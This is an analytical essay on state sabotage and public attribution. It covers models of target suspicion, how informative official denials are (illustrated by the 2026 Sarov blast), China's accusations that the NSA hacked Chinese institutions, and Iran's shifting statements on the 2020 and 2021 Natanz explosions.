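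Once the target expects sabotage, attacks no longer help the attacker, but it cannot safely stop them. A target that assumes its readings are being halved will double an accurate one and become overconfident. Vićić and colleagues conclude that an attacker may end up worse off than if it had never been able to attack. A state that is bad at such sabotage but has a reputation for it is also worse off, since its enemies will blame sabotage for real failures and dismiss them. Vićić and colleagues therefore advise states to keep these abilities secret, even though advertising them might deter attacks.

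The model probably makes targets a little too easy to fool, because it keeps the target's suspicion at its starting level however bad the reading is. Attacks produce bad readings, so a bad reading should make the target more suspicious. If the target in the example had at first considered every chance of success equally likely, an initial suspicion of one in five, rather than one in three, would be enough to keep it going.

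### Iran and North Korea as tests of the model

Vićić and colleagues suggest that doubts caused by Stuxnet helped bring Iran to negotiate, though they admit that nobody can know what would have happened without the worm. Secret talks with the United States were developing by late 2010, and in 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

The dates fit the model poorly. Iran knew about the sabotage almost five years before it signed the agreement, and according to the model this knowledge should have restored its confidence. The paper's explanation is that the talks had gained momentum by then. But Iran was installing thousands more centrifuges in those years, which a government would not do if it had lost faith in its engineers. Much heavier sanctions after 2011 and a new president in 2013 are simpler explanations for the deal.

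Iran's later behaviour supports the model better, because its officials became quick to suspect sabotage when something broke. The paper exaggerates this once, by saying that Iran immediately accused Israel over the 2020 Natanz explosion. Iran withheld the cause at first.

North Korea may have suspected sabotage from early on. Seven of its first eight tests of one missile failed, and the *New York Times* reported that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, ordered an investigation into whether the United States was responsible. Kim built his missile scientists luxury flats, held rallies for them and gave one a piggy-back ride, rather than punishing them. The program went on to succeed. His behavior matches the model's prediction for a suspicious target.

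Experts disagree about whether the United States seriously tried to sabotage those missiles. If it did not, Kim was simply patient with engineers who were having ordinary trouble with a new missile, and his patience would have worked whether or not he suspected anybody. The case would then provide little evidence about sabotage, though it would still show how similar sabotage and ordinary failure look from outside.

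### How little a denial tells an outsider

Governments often call sabotage an accident, either because they are lying or because they believe it. They describe real accidents the same way, so an official denial of sabotage gives an outsider less information than it seems to.

In a hypothetical example, saboteurs caused 300 of 1,000 explosions at strategic sites. Officials said "accident" after 95 per cent of the real accidents and 70 per cent of the sabotage. The arithmetic works the same way with other figures.

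| | Explosions | Officials say "accident" | Officials say something else or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Sabotage | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 875 | 125 |

Officials blame an accident for 875 explosions, of which saboteurs caused 210, or 24 per cent. An outsider should therefore put the chance of sabotage at 30 per cent before the official statement and 24 per cent after it, a drop of only six points.

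An outsider learns more when officials do not blame an accident. Of the 125 explosions that officials did not blame on an accident, 90 (72 per cent) were sabotage. This is one reason Iran's refusal to give a cause in July 2020 attracted so much attention.

The 210 false statements include both lies and honest mistakes. An outsider can judge how reliable the officials are without knowing how many there are of each, because even honest officials are poor witnesses if the saboteurs fooled them. But the difference matters for explaining the government's motives, because a list of false denials will make the government look more secretive than it is if some of them were sincere.

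A denial is stronger evidence when it comes from a government that usually complains about sabotage. If officials described only 20 per cent of sabotage cases as accidents, an official statement that an event was an accident would reduce the probability of sabotage from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. Repeating a denial adds almost no evidence, because three ministries repeating one investigator's conclusion are still giving only one opinion.

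### The explosion at Sarov

An explosion killed five people on the evening of 3 December 2026 at Sarov, the closed city where Russia designs its nuclear weapons. The nuclear centre there announced an "abnormal situation" with "grave consequences" the next morning (The Insider, *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center*, 2026). Later that day its own commission blamed a powder charge that had "detonated on its own" in a workshop for conventional munitions (Meduza, *Russia’s top nuclear weapons lab says the blast that killed five workers*, 2026). Rosatom, the state corporation that owns the centre, said it was still investigating (ABC News, *Blast inside Russia’s main nuclear research center kills 5, officials say*, 2026).

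By 5 December nobody had published any evidence of sabotage, but two circumstances invited suspicion. Drones struck the surrounding region later the same night, and Russian media reported that one of the dead may have helped develop the Oreshnik missile.

The drone attack is weak evidence of sabotage. The explosion happened at about nine in the evening, and the drone attack reportedly came later, overnight into 4 December. Ukraine's military claimed a strike on a munitions factory at Dzerzhinsk, roughly 150 kilometres away, and did not mention the nuclear centre at Sarov.

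Ukraine also denied any part in the explosion. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the president's office said Russia might be planning to blame Ukraine to justify escalation. The denial is not strong evidence, because a saboteur might deny involvement too. But Ukraine was openly claiming other attacks in the same region, and a successful attack on Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory would have been a considerable achievement.

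Russia did not make the accusation that Ukraine had predicted. It told the IAEA that the explosion happened during "experimental work involving non-nuclear explosives" and had nothing to do with any external influence. The New Indian Express' *Blast at Russia’s main nuclear arms research center kills 5* (2026) carries the IAEA's statement to the Associated Press. That statement relays what Russian officials told the agency and is not an independent finding that the explosion was an accident.

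Russia took most of the day to answer the IAEA, and diplomats told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency could not get any information at first. The delay means little, because Russia does not have to report accidents at military sites or accidents without a radiation risk, as RBC-Ukraine (2026) noted in its summary of the newspaper's report. Finland's radiation authority found nothing abnormal in the air, which supports Russia's claim that the explosion involved no nuclear material but does not show what set off the charge.

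Russia has a bad record of concealment, but mostly of accidents. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia tells IAEA Sarov nuclear center blast occurred during ‘explosives experiment’* (2026) gives two examples. In August 2019 a failed test of a nuclear-powered engine killed five people, and the authorities waited several days before urging residents to leave. In 2017 Moscow first denied and later admitted that radiation had risen in the Urals after a suspected accident at the Mayak plant. A government this secretive about accidents will sound evasive whatever has happened, so evasiveness about the Sarov blast would not suggest sabotage.

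The invented 30 per cent is probably too high a starting point for Sarov, because workers there were handling explosives in an experimental workshop, where accidents are a known danger. If an outsider starts at 10 per cent and the other figures stay the same, hearing the official explanation should lower their estimate of the chance of sabotage to between 7 and 8 per cent. An accident is the most likely explanation, mainly because of the work the five people were doing. Russia's account makes it only slightly more likely.

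## The view that naming the attacker serves the target better

Russia blamed nobody for the explosion at its Sarov nuclear centre on 3 December 2026, which was probably an accident. China has lately been much more willing to make accusations. Since 2022 it has repeatedly and publicly accused the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, of breaking into Chinese networks. It has also published the names of people it says work for the NSA. Beijing presumably expects to gain something from these announcements that it would not gain by staying silent.

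### What a target can gain

Baram argues that a government that names its attacker can win allies, gain influence over norms, and become a model for other countries facing the same threat. Egloff and Smeets (2021) add in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that silence does harm, because other governments may take years without a complaint as acceptance. A government also has to name a culprit before it can impose sanctions or condemn anyone at the United Nations.

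Publicity can warn other possible victims. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, gave this reason for her agency's decision to openly blame Russian military intelligence for exploiting a software flaw. She said network administrators have more flaws than they have time to fix, but they hurry to fix one when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Publicity also hurts an attacker that used secret, expensive tools, because it must build new ones, but does little harm to one that used tools anyone can download.

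Outsiders normally can't see how good a government is at tracing intruders, but a well-supported accusation demonstrates its skill. The accusation can also help the agency that traced the intruders defend its budget.

The Netherlands gained several of these benefits in 2018. On 13 April Dutch officers caught four members of Russian military intelligence in a car near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The organisation was examining the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England. The Dutch government expelled the men but said nothing publicly until 4 October, and used the time to gather support. Within a day of its announcement, 17 other states and two international organisations backed it or made accusations of their own. The Dutch could display the men's equipment and a receipt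 for their taxi to Moscow airport without exposing a secret source.

Most governments trace hackers through computer networks rather than catching them in person, and publishing the evidence shows the attacker how the target found it. The attacker may then fall silent or change its methods, leaving the target unable to watch it. Egloff and Smeets therefore advise governments to learn as much as they can from an intruder before going public. They also note that politics affects the timing. In 2014, while preparing for a summit with China, the United States unsealed charges against Chinese military hackers, which pushed cybersecurity up the agenda.

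### Does naming deter?

Egloff and Smeets doubt that publicity makes attackers stop. They cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups that outsiders had exposed. The exposures did not deter similar behaviour later, but the hackers paused their operations, which suggests that publicity at least caused them trouble.

A government that wants to look powerful enough to ignore the rules may even welcome an accusation. Other states may also copy operations they read about. Some observers think Iran expanded its online influence campaigns partly because Russia's had attracted so much attention in the United States.

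Accusations of spying are especially unlikely to shame anyone, because nearly every government spies and international law has few rules on peacetime espionage. Egloff and Smeets recommend that a government hoping to set norms publicly blame others for acts it would not want to commit itself, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. Sabotage of a power grid would be a much better case than the theft of a university's passwords.

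### How China used to complain

For years China answered foreign accusations of hacking by saying that they lacked evidence and that China was itself a victim. It pointed to the American surveillance that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 but rarely described a particular break-in (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). The American security company SentinelOne found in 2024 that no leading Chinese security firm had independently traced a hack inside China to the United States between the first reports on Stuxnet and the summer of 2021. SentinelOne attributes this to government policy rather than a lack of skill, and thinks Chinese firms had been writing such reports but withholding them since at least 2016.

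In a joint statement in July 2021, the United States, Britain and the European Union condemned China over hackers who had exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers so indiscriminately that they left thousands of organisations open to other intruders. Chinese state media then began, in early 2022, to publish English-language articles alongside security firms' reports on American hacking. SentinelOne counted two mentions of the NSA in the state newspaper *Global Times* in 2021, neither of them about hacking, and 24 in connection with hacking in 2022.

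One of the early reports, and among the most detailed, came in February 2022, when the Chinese research group Pangu Lab published 50 pages on a piece of malware (SecurityWeek, *Chinese Researchers Detail Linux Backdoor of NSA-Linked Equation Group*). Pangu Lab linked it to the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team of hackers widely believed to be the NSA's. According to Schneier (2022), in *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation*, Pangu Lab noticed the intrusion in 2013 but identified the intruders with the help of NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2016 and 2017. It then waited about five years to publish.

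### The university in Xi'an

China's first detailed accusation on behalf of a named Chinese victim concerned Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which specialises in aeronautical and space research. On 22 June 2022 the university announced that hackers abroad had sent phishing emails to its staff and students. The university said the emails had not caused a massive data leak, according to Times Higher Education.

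On 5 September the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a government body working with the Chinese security company 360, accused the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), of more than ten thousand attacks on Chinese networks in recent years and the theft of over 140 gigabytes of valuable data.

CVERC's *西北工业大学遭美国NSA网络攻击事件调查报告(之一)* (2022), the first part of its findings, lists 41 tools and 54 intermediate computers, spread across 17 countries, that the hackers allegedly used against the university. It gives four American internet addresses, with the last digits masked, and names two alleged cover companies. CVERC also claimed to have evidence on 13 people in the United States, more than 60 contracts and about 170 electronic files. It did not publish the files, but it printed the birth date and education of Robert Joyce, a former head of TAO who was by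 then the NSA's cybersecurity director.

inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), by the Australian researcher Lina Lau, collects further reasons Chinese investigators gave for blaming the NSA. They said the intruders did 98 per cent of their work between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, and none at weekends or on two American public holidays. One intruder forgot to change a script's settings before running it, and the error message revealed a folder name that the investigators associated with TAO. Sixteen of the 41 tools matched those in the Shadow Brokers' leak, and another 23 were about 97 per cent similar. Lau stresses that no independent party has verified the claims.

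The working hours are weaker evidence of an American attacker than they seem. Nine to four on the American east coast is late evening to early morning in Xi'an, when any intruder would prefer to work because the university's technicians are asleep. The lack of activity on weekends and holidays is better evidence, since an intruder avoiding technicians would have found those days convenient too. But a careful impostor could also stop work on American holidays such as Independence Day. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* warns that skilled hackers sometimes plant false clues of this kind.

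The tools are strong evidence only if the intrusion came before the leak, because anybody could download them afterwards. Sceptics cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) doubted the accusation partly because one tool was over ten years old and had leaked more than five years earlier. CVERC's report doesn't date the intrusions, but it identifies Joyce as TAO's head at the time of the theft and says he held that job from 2013 to 2017. If both statements are right, at least part of the intrusion took place before the leak or around the same time, and old tools would be expected.

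This would also mean that China waited about five years or more to disclose that part of the attack. The 2022 phishing emails were much more recent, and the September report does not mention them. The emails may have led investigators to an older intrusion, or given China an occasion to reveal one it already knew about.

### From Wuhan to the time centre

The next big accusation came with almost no evidence. On 26 July 2023, officials in Wuhan announced that an "overseas organisation" had attacked equipment at the city's earthquake monitoring centre. State media named the United States, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesperson's Remarks on Hacker Group With Overseas Government Background* (2023) referred only to a hacker group backed by a foreign government. The ministry could thus benefit from the accusation without naming the United States itself. Reuters noted, in a report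 carried by Rappler, that the Wuhan authorities had not said when the attack took place.

The Record's *China accuses U.S. of hacking earthquake monitoring equipment* said it was unclear how stolen earthquake readings could threaten national security. In August a CVERC engineer suggested that the hackers wanted to locate underground structures, according to CPO Magazine's *China Blames US Intelligence Agencies for Cyber Attack on Wuhan Emergency System*. That is plausible, because seismic data can reveal what lies below ground, where armies build bunkers. But *Global Times* attributed the findings to a report by CVERC and 360, and more than six months later SentinelOne could not find that report on either organisation's website.

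In April 2025 the police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. They also accused the three of attacking Huawei and infrastructure in the surrounding province (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). *Three NSA agents wanted by Harbin Police over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reports that the police thought artificial intelligence had probably assisted the attacks. The published evidence included a claim that the NSA had sent "unknown encrypted data packets" to certain Windows computers (Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted in Fortune, 2025). Outsiders can conclude very little from that, since encrypted data is ordinary internet traffic.

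In October 2025, China made a more serious accusation. The Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which produces the country's official time. Banks, power grids, telephone networks and the armed forces rely on accurate clocks. Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reports the ministry's claim that the NSA stole data from employees' phones in 2022, then attacked the centre's internal networks in 2023 and 2024. The ministry's post did not include its evidence, but China's national computer emergency team published a technical analysis separately.

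China used the case again in August 2026. On the 26th the United States announced it had seized the domains of two platforms that it said Chinese state hackers used. Outlook India's *China Rejects US ‘State-Sponsored Hacking’ Charge, Accuses Washington Of Double Standards* lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the alleged victims. The next day Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the attack on the time centre showed that America was preparing for large-scale destructive operations against China. He complained that Washington had never responded to the accusation.

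Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, added new allegations from an unnamed cybersecurity expert that two hacking groups are American. NightEagle, which Chinese analysts have watched since 2023, allegedly stole emails from firms working on semiconductors, quantum technology and large language models. UTG-Q-020 allegedly entered government offices through their contractors in late 2025. The article gives no technical data that would let a reader check who runs either group.

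The table compares who made each accusation, how long China waited, and how the United States replied.

| Accusation | Accuser | Delay before disclosure | American reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| University in Xi'an, September 2022 | CVERC and 360 | About five months for the phishing emails; probably five years or more for older intrusions | NSA did not immediately comment (Hong Kong Free Press) |
| Earthquake centre in Wuhan, July 2023 | City officials and state media | Unknown | Embassy did not immediately comment (Rappler) |
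| Asian Winter Games, April 2025 | Harbin police | About two months | Embassy did not immediately comment (Fortune) |
| National Time Service Center, October 2025 | Ministry of State Security | About three years from the first alleged theft (Associated Press) | None by August 2026, according to China (Feng) |
| Government offices, August 2026 | Unnamed expert in *Global Times* | About eight months (Feng) | None quoted (Feng) |

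American silence is weak evidence of whether the accusations are true. Intelligence agencies commonly decline to discuss their operations, so the NSA would probably respond to a true accusation the same way as to a false one.

### Why China makes accusations

The most common explanation is that China names attackers to retaliate for American accusations, and the timing often supports this. The Harbin police published their wanted list a month after the United States charged 12 Chinese nationals over hacking, and in August 2026 China replied within a day. The wanted list also copied an American method, since Washington had been issuing wanted posters for Chinese hackers for years.

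Weber (2025), in *China’s attribution strategy has changed; it’s time for us to catch up*, noticed that China also chooses whom to answer. When Germany, Japan or Taiwan accuses it alone, China usually ignores or denies the charge. When they accuse it jointly with the United States, China accuses the Americans in return. Weber suggests that Beijing sees the NSA's record as the weak point in any joint statement. Global Times (2025) reported one such reply to a joint accusation, in which a foreign ministry spokesman pointed out that the United States had eavesdropped on some of its partners.

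Diplomacy helps explain the choice of audience. In 2023 Microsoft and several Western governments accused a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon of hiding in American infrastructure to disrupt it in a future conflict. CVERC replied in April 2024 that Western intelligence had invented the group, and China's delegate repeated the claim at a UN meeting on cybersecurity that July. CVERC published a later report on Volt Typhoon in German, Japanese and French, which it had not done with any earlier report. It probably meant the translations to persuade people outside China.

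Other announcements do seem aimed at a Chinese audience. The Ministry of State Security opened a public WeChat account in the summer of 2023, at about the time of the Wuhan accusation, and used it to describe foreign spies it had caught. In May 2026 it posted a warning about foreign spying on rare earths, chips and artificial intelligence, and criticized officials who broke secrecy rules for convenience or money. Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI* reproduces much of the warning. The ministry has good reason to keep reminding people of foreign spies if it wants them to follow inconvenient secrecy rules.

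China also wants to show that it can detect American hackers. After the Xi'an report, the Chinese-language *Global Times* said investigators had broken America's "one-way transparency", its ability to see into Chinese networks without China noticing. The paper recommended that other victims of the NSA around the world follow the university's example.

This message suits the companies that detect the attacks. In Feng's article, 360 said it had identified 60 foreign hacking groups and described how its AI products help analysts find intruders. The advertising was probably a side benefit for 360, since the government decides when such findings appear.

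These motives can operate together, but retaliation best explains the timing of the Harbin and 2026 accusations. It explains the Xi'an report less well, because that report appeared 14 months after the 2021 joint statement. Huang, an analyst quoted by Tech Monitor, sees the reports as part of China's longer habit of answering criticism in kind. When Washington condemns China's treatment of the Uyghurs, for example, Beijing publishes complaints about human rights in America. Huang also expected China to add more technical detail over time to make its reports more persuasive.

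### Whether to believe the accusations

SentinelOne mainly criticises Chinese firms for withholding the technical data that would let others check their work. Until 2023 the firms relied heavily on leaked American documents. A Chinese industry association's 2023 review of American hacking had nearly 150 citations, fewer than a third of them to Chinese firms. SentinelOne argues that from mid-2023 China stopped even pretending to offer technical proof. The 2025 time centre analysis, which came after this criticism, is a partial exception.

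According to Weber, CVERC misrepresented research by two American companies to argue that Volt Typhoon was really a criminal gang. This has further damaged its credibility, and readers have reason to be wary of what it says about evidence they cannot see.

The best excuse for the missing data, offered by SentinelOne itself, is that China's secrecy laws probably forbid firms to publish it. CVERC promised in 2022 to release more details in stages. Any government that publishes everything it knows will also teach intruders how to avoid detection. American prosecutors withhold secrets too, but they may eventually have to prove their charges in court. Italy extradited one Chinese hacking suspect to the United States in April 2026.

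The accusations may be true even though the evidence is thin. The NSA's job is to break into foreign networks, and a Chinese university that does military research is an obvious target. American officials privately confirmed to reporters one of the human spying cases that the Ministry of State Security had publicised. Judging by the leaked tools and the likely dates, the Xi'an accusation is probably true in outline. The Wuhan accusation is possible but unsupported.

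If China's accusations are true, they suggest that naming the NSA did not deter it. Beijing says the Americans attacked the time centre's networks in the two years after the Xi'an report, and then attacked the Winter Games. The NSA may still have lost some tools or access because of the publicity, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### The victims China names

China's accusations have mostly concerned a university, civilian infrastructure, companies and a sporting event, and most of them allege spying. CVERC's first report on the Xi'an break-in lists stolen network settings, passwords and logs. It doesn't mention weapons research, even though the university's military research would have interested the NSA most. China publicized the break-in but revealed little about what the hackers might have learned.

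The time centre case comes closest to sabotage. Beijing said the Americans had positioned themselves to disrupt the centre later, much as Washington had said of Volt Typhoon, but it did not report that they had stopped or altered any clocks. The foreign ministry used stronger words about the Winter Games. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025), Lin said the attacks had caused "grave harm" to the security of infrastructure, national defence and finance, among other things, but he did not identify any damaged machines.

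China is not known to have admitted that sabotage physically damaged one of its weapons programs. Perhaps nobody has managed such an attack, Chinese engineers have mistaken one for a fault, or China has hidden one. Public records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

China is willing to publicise physical sabotage in some cases. In April 1955 a bomb destroyed an airliner carrying Chinese delegates to a conference in Indonesia, and Beijing promptly blamed the United States and the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan. The passengers were civilians on a diplomatic mission, so China could present itself as the victim without revealing any military secret.

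A state gains less from publicity when the target is a damaged weapons program. A report on the break-in at Xi'an can help other universities find the same malware, but few institutions could use a warning about sabotaged missile parts. Rivals might also learn from the details how China builds its missiles and how many it had lost. China would find it harder to win sympathy for a missile factory than for a university or a sports event.

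A government can still decide that the advantages of naming the attacker outweigh the drawbacks. Iran publicly accused Israel of causing the explosion that cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, even though this meant admitting that its most important nuclear site had been physically sabotaged.

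## Iran's changing accounts of Natanz in 2020 and 2021

Iran took 52 days to confirm that sabotage had caused the explosion at Natanz on 2 July 2020, and it did not officially accuse another state that summer. After a second explosion there on 11 April 2021, it spoke of terrorism within hours and accused Israel the next day. The site, the Iranian president and the suspected attacker were the same both times, which makes it easier to see what else might have changed Iran's response.

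### From an empty shed to sabotage

On the morning of 2 July 2020, Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, reported an "incident" in a building "under construction", according to the National Iranian American Council (NIAC 2020). The first statements also called the building an empty "shed" (Iran Times 2020). Both descriptions were misleading. The building opened in 2018, according to the Arms Control Association, and Davar (2020) writes that Ali Akbar Salehi, the organization's head, described the building's assembly halls to state television that June.

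Officials were already contradicting each other that day. An unnamed security official told Press TV that there was no evidence of sabotage (EA WorldView, 2020), while the state news agency IRNA published an article about possible sabotage by Israel or the United States. On 3 July the Supreme National Security Council withheld the cause, citing "security considerations". The same day, three other officials told Reuters anonymously that they believed the cause was a cyberattack, but cited no evidence.

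On 5 July Kamalvandi admitted "significant damage" that could slow the production of advanced centrifuges. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hints a cyber attack caused fire at nuclear facility* (2020) reports that he promised a bigger building with better equipment.

Two days later Nour News, an outlet close to the Security Council, called the explosion "a deliberate attack". According to EA WorldView (2020), Nour News reasoned that the attackers had struck at two in the morning, when security was lighter and casualties were unlikely, and had chosen a building with no nuclear material in it. But on 10 July the Foreign Ministry's spokesman said it was too early to confirm a cause.

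On 31 July Mojtaba Zolnour, who chaired parliament's national security committee, ruled out "a drone, missile, bomb or rocket attack" but said there were traces of an explosion that started inside the building. He had probably ruled out only an attack from outside, although AFP's *Iran rules out attack as cause of nuclear site incident* (2020) makes his statement sound like a denial of any attack.

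Kamalvandi finally confirmed "sabotage" on 23 August, and left it to security officials to explain how the explosion happened and what materials caused it, according to AFP's *Iran says 'sabotage' caused Natanz nuclear site blast* (2020). RFE/RL's *Iran Confirms Blast At Natanz Nuclear Facility Was 'Sabotage'* notes that he did not say whether the saboteurs were Iranians or foreigners.

Iran was slow to disclose what happened at Natanz, but it was more open about it than about other explosions that summer. On 26 June, an explosion at the Khojir missile plant lit up the sky over Tehran. The Defence Ministry blamed leaking gas tanks at Parchin, a different military site, but satellite images showed the damage at Khojir. The Iran Primer's *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran* (2020) found that the government blamed accidents for nearly all of the other 19 incidents it listed. Many of them probably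 were accidents.

### An email from the "Cheetahs of the Homeland"

Iran could not have kept the 2020 explosion completely secret. Hours before the official announcement, an unknown group called the Cheetahs of the Homeland sent journalists at BBC Persian and elsewhere a statement and a video claiming responsibility. Its members said they were dissidents inside Iran's security services and had attacked a building above ground so that the government could not deny it.

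The early email shows that the sender knew about the explosion before the public did, but it doesn't show that the group was real. BBC Persian warned its audience that foreign agents might be posing as Iranian dissidents. DFRLab also suspected the group was a front, and noted that Iran had used invented groups to claim cyberattacks on Saudi Arabia. The Cheetahs promised more explosions, but had apparently gone quiet by the time DFRLab wrote about them.

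Whoever sent the email had prepared for an Iranian cover-up. The email may have prompted Iran to announce the "incident", although Iran would probably have had to say something once satellites photographed the roof.

### From a power cut to "nuclear terrorism"

On 10 April 2021, Iran's national nuclear technology day, an engineer at Natanz told President Hassan Rouhani on television that the "terrorist move" of the previous July had not stopped the work there. Iran also started a cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges, which are much faster than the IR-1s that did most of the enrichment at Natanz.

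Early the next morning the power failed. The Atomic Energy Organization first reported an accident in the electricity network, with no casualties or pollution. Al Jazeera's *Iran calls blackout at Natanz atomic site ‘nuclear terrorism’* reports that a member of parliament, Malek Shariati Niasar, called the event "very suspicious" on Twitter and raised the possibility of infiltration. It also reports that Israel's public radio station, Kan, cited intelligence sources as saying that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had carried out a cyberattack. Later that day Salehi condemned "nuclear terrorism" but blamed only unnamed "opponents" of Iran's progress, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Says Blackout At Atomic Site Act Of 'Nuclear Terrorism'* (2021).

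On 12 April, Foreign Ministry spokesman Saeed Khatibzadeh said that Israel was "of course" responsible and promised revenge (AFP's *Israel 'of course' behind nuclear site attack* (2021)). Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif was more careful in his letter to the United Nations that day. He listed Israel's earlier attacks and threats, but wrote that Iran was "refraining from any final judgement as to the culprit" until it had investigated (full letter in The Iran Primer (2021)).

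Iran responded to the sabotage by telling the IAEA on 13 April that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, up from 20 per cent. Inspectors verified on 17 April that production had begun. Iran declared that the first product was 55.3 per cent uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Iran made the material in a pilot plant at Natanz, using two small groups of advanced centrifuges, so it did not have to wait for repairs to the main plant.

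State television reported on the day production began that the intelligence ministry had identified a suspect, Reza Karimi, 43, who had left the country before the explosion. It showed a card with his photograph and the words "Interpol Wanted", according to SowetanLIVE's *Iran state TV identifies man it says was behind blast at Natanz* (2021). The report did not explain how Karimi had got into one of Iran's most closely guarded sites, and the ministry had issued no official statement by the following day, as Oman Observer's *Iran asks Interpol to arrest ‘sabotage’ suspect* (2021) noted. A month later, Interpol's public list still did not include him. His absence does little to discredit the accusation, because Interpol rejects many Iranian requests as political, according to Iran Times (2021).

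### How many centrifuges Iran lost

A centrifuge has to slow down in stages. If the power and the backup supply fail together, the rotor can start to shake, hit the casing and break apart. Technicians may not see the damage until they take off the casing. In *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Zetter offers this as a reason officials first denied any damage and then admitted it.

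Kamalvandi described a "small explosion" whose effects Iran could quickly repair. He was speaking from a hospital bed after falling about seven metres into a hole while visiting the site. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA inspector, told Zetter that nuclear plants do not normally have open holes that deep, so Kamalvandi had probably walked into a badly damaged area.

Khatibzadeh said the attack had affected only IR-1 centrifuges, and gave no number. Alireza Zakani, a conservative who headed parliament's research centre, said it had destroyed "thousands", according to NIAC's *Rouhani Voices Support for Talks with the US* (2021). The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, estimated that about 5,000 IR-1s were offline (JNS's *Natanz blast likely took 5,000 centrifuges offline, though its progression is troublesome*).

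The best estimate came in June, after the IAEA had reported which cascades were receiving uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) concluded that the attack had apparently destroyed 15 cascades of IR-1 centrifuges and three of the newer IR-2m model, half of those installed. If each cascade held about 164 centrifuges, Iran lost roughly 3,000. The plant's production of low-enriched uranium fell by at least half.

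These figures support Zakani's "thousands" and suggest that Khatibzadeh was wrong to say that only IR-1s had been damaged. They are also compatible with 5,000 machines being offline, since a centrifuge can stop without breaking. But the institute inferred that centrifuges had been destroyed because they were idle. Iran Times suspected that the government was using the attack as an excuse to replace working IR-1s with models that the 2015 nuclear deal did not allow. If so, some of the idle cascades may have been intact.

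Early Israeli estimates put the delay at nine months, while Iran called the impact very minor. The Jerusalem Post's *The truth about the Natanz explosion impact revealed* concluded from the IAEA's figures that the actual impact was somewhere between the two.

### What had changed in 283 days

Iran was quicker to call the 2021 explosion sabotage than the 2020 one, even though the damage in 2020 was easier to see. The 2020 explosion wrecked a building above ground, and Iran published a photograph of it the same day. The 2021 explosion did its worst damage in an underground hall that outsiders could not photograph. The visibility of the damage therefore does not explain why Iran acknowledged sabotage sooner in 2021.

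The visibility of the damage helps explain what Iran said about it. In 2020 Iran admitted significant damage within three days, because anyone could see the scorched walls. In 2021 the damage was in an underground hall, and Iran never published a figure for its losses. But inspectors visited the hall and would eventually report which cascades were running, so Iran could hide the losses for only about seven weeks.

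Israeli leaks better explain Iran's changing accounts. In July 2020 the *New York Times* quoted an unnamed "Middle Eastern intelligence official" who blamed Israel, and Israel's foreign minister, Gabi Ashkenazi, said his country took actions "better left unsaid". In April 2021 almost all Israeli news outlets attributed the blackout to Israel, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran's Zarif vows revenge for Israeli attack on Natanz nuclear site*. Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, demanded an investigation into the leaks, complaining, "We can't operate when everyone is babbling" (The Jerusalem Post's *Gantz asks Shin Bet to open an investigation into security leaks*).

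Once Israeli media had credited Israel with the 2021 attack, Iran could hardly persuade anyone that it was an electrical fault. Zarif's letter cited this boasting as evidence. But the American report of July 2020 had also pointed to Israel within three days, and Iran still waited seven weeks to confirm sabotage. The leaks made it harder for Iran to stay silent in 2021, but they gave it little reason to complain as loudly as it did.

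The nuclear talks in Vienna gave Iran a reason to blame Israel. The second explosion came a week after Iran and the United States began negotiating indirectly over a return to the 2015 deal. Blaming Israel let Iran present the attack as an attempt to wreck diplomacy and its own move to 60 per cent enrichment as a response to a crime, although the higher enrichment also gave it more to trade. Rouhani said openly that Iran's enemies wanted it to negotiate with an empty hand, but that it would arrive "with a full hand".

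Iran had less to gain from publicity in July 2020, when there were no such talks and Washington was trying to extend a United Nations arms embargo on Iran. That month Abbas Araghchi, then a deputy foreign minister, warned against giving the United States "excuses" as its election approached. He was talking about Iran's dispute with the IAEA, not the explosion, but a public quarrel with Israel could have provided an excuse just as easily.

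The change of American president probably mattered for the same reason. In July 2020 the president was Donald Trump, who had ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani that January. The election was four months away, so Iran had good reason to avoid a crisis and wait. By April 2021 Joe Biden was president and wanted to restore the nuclear deal.

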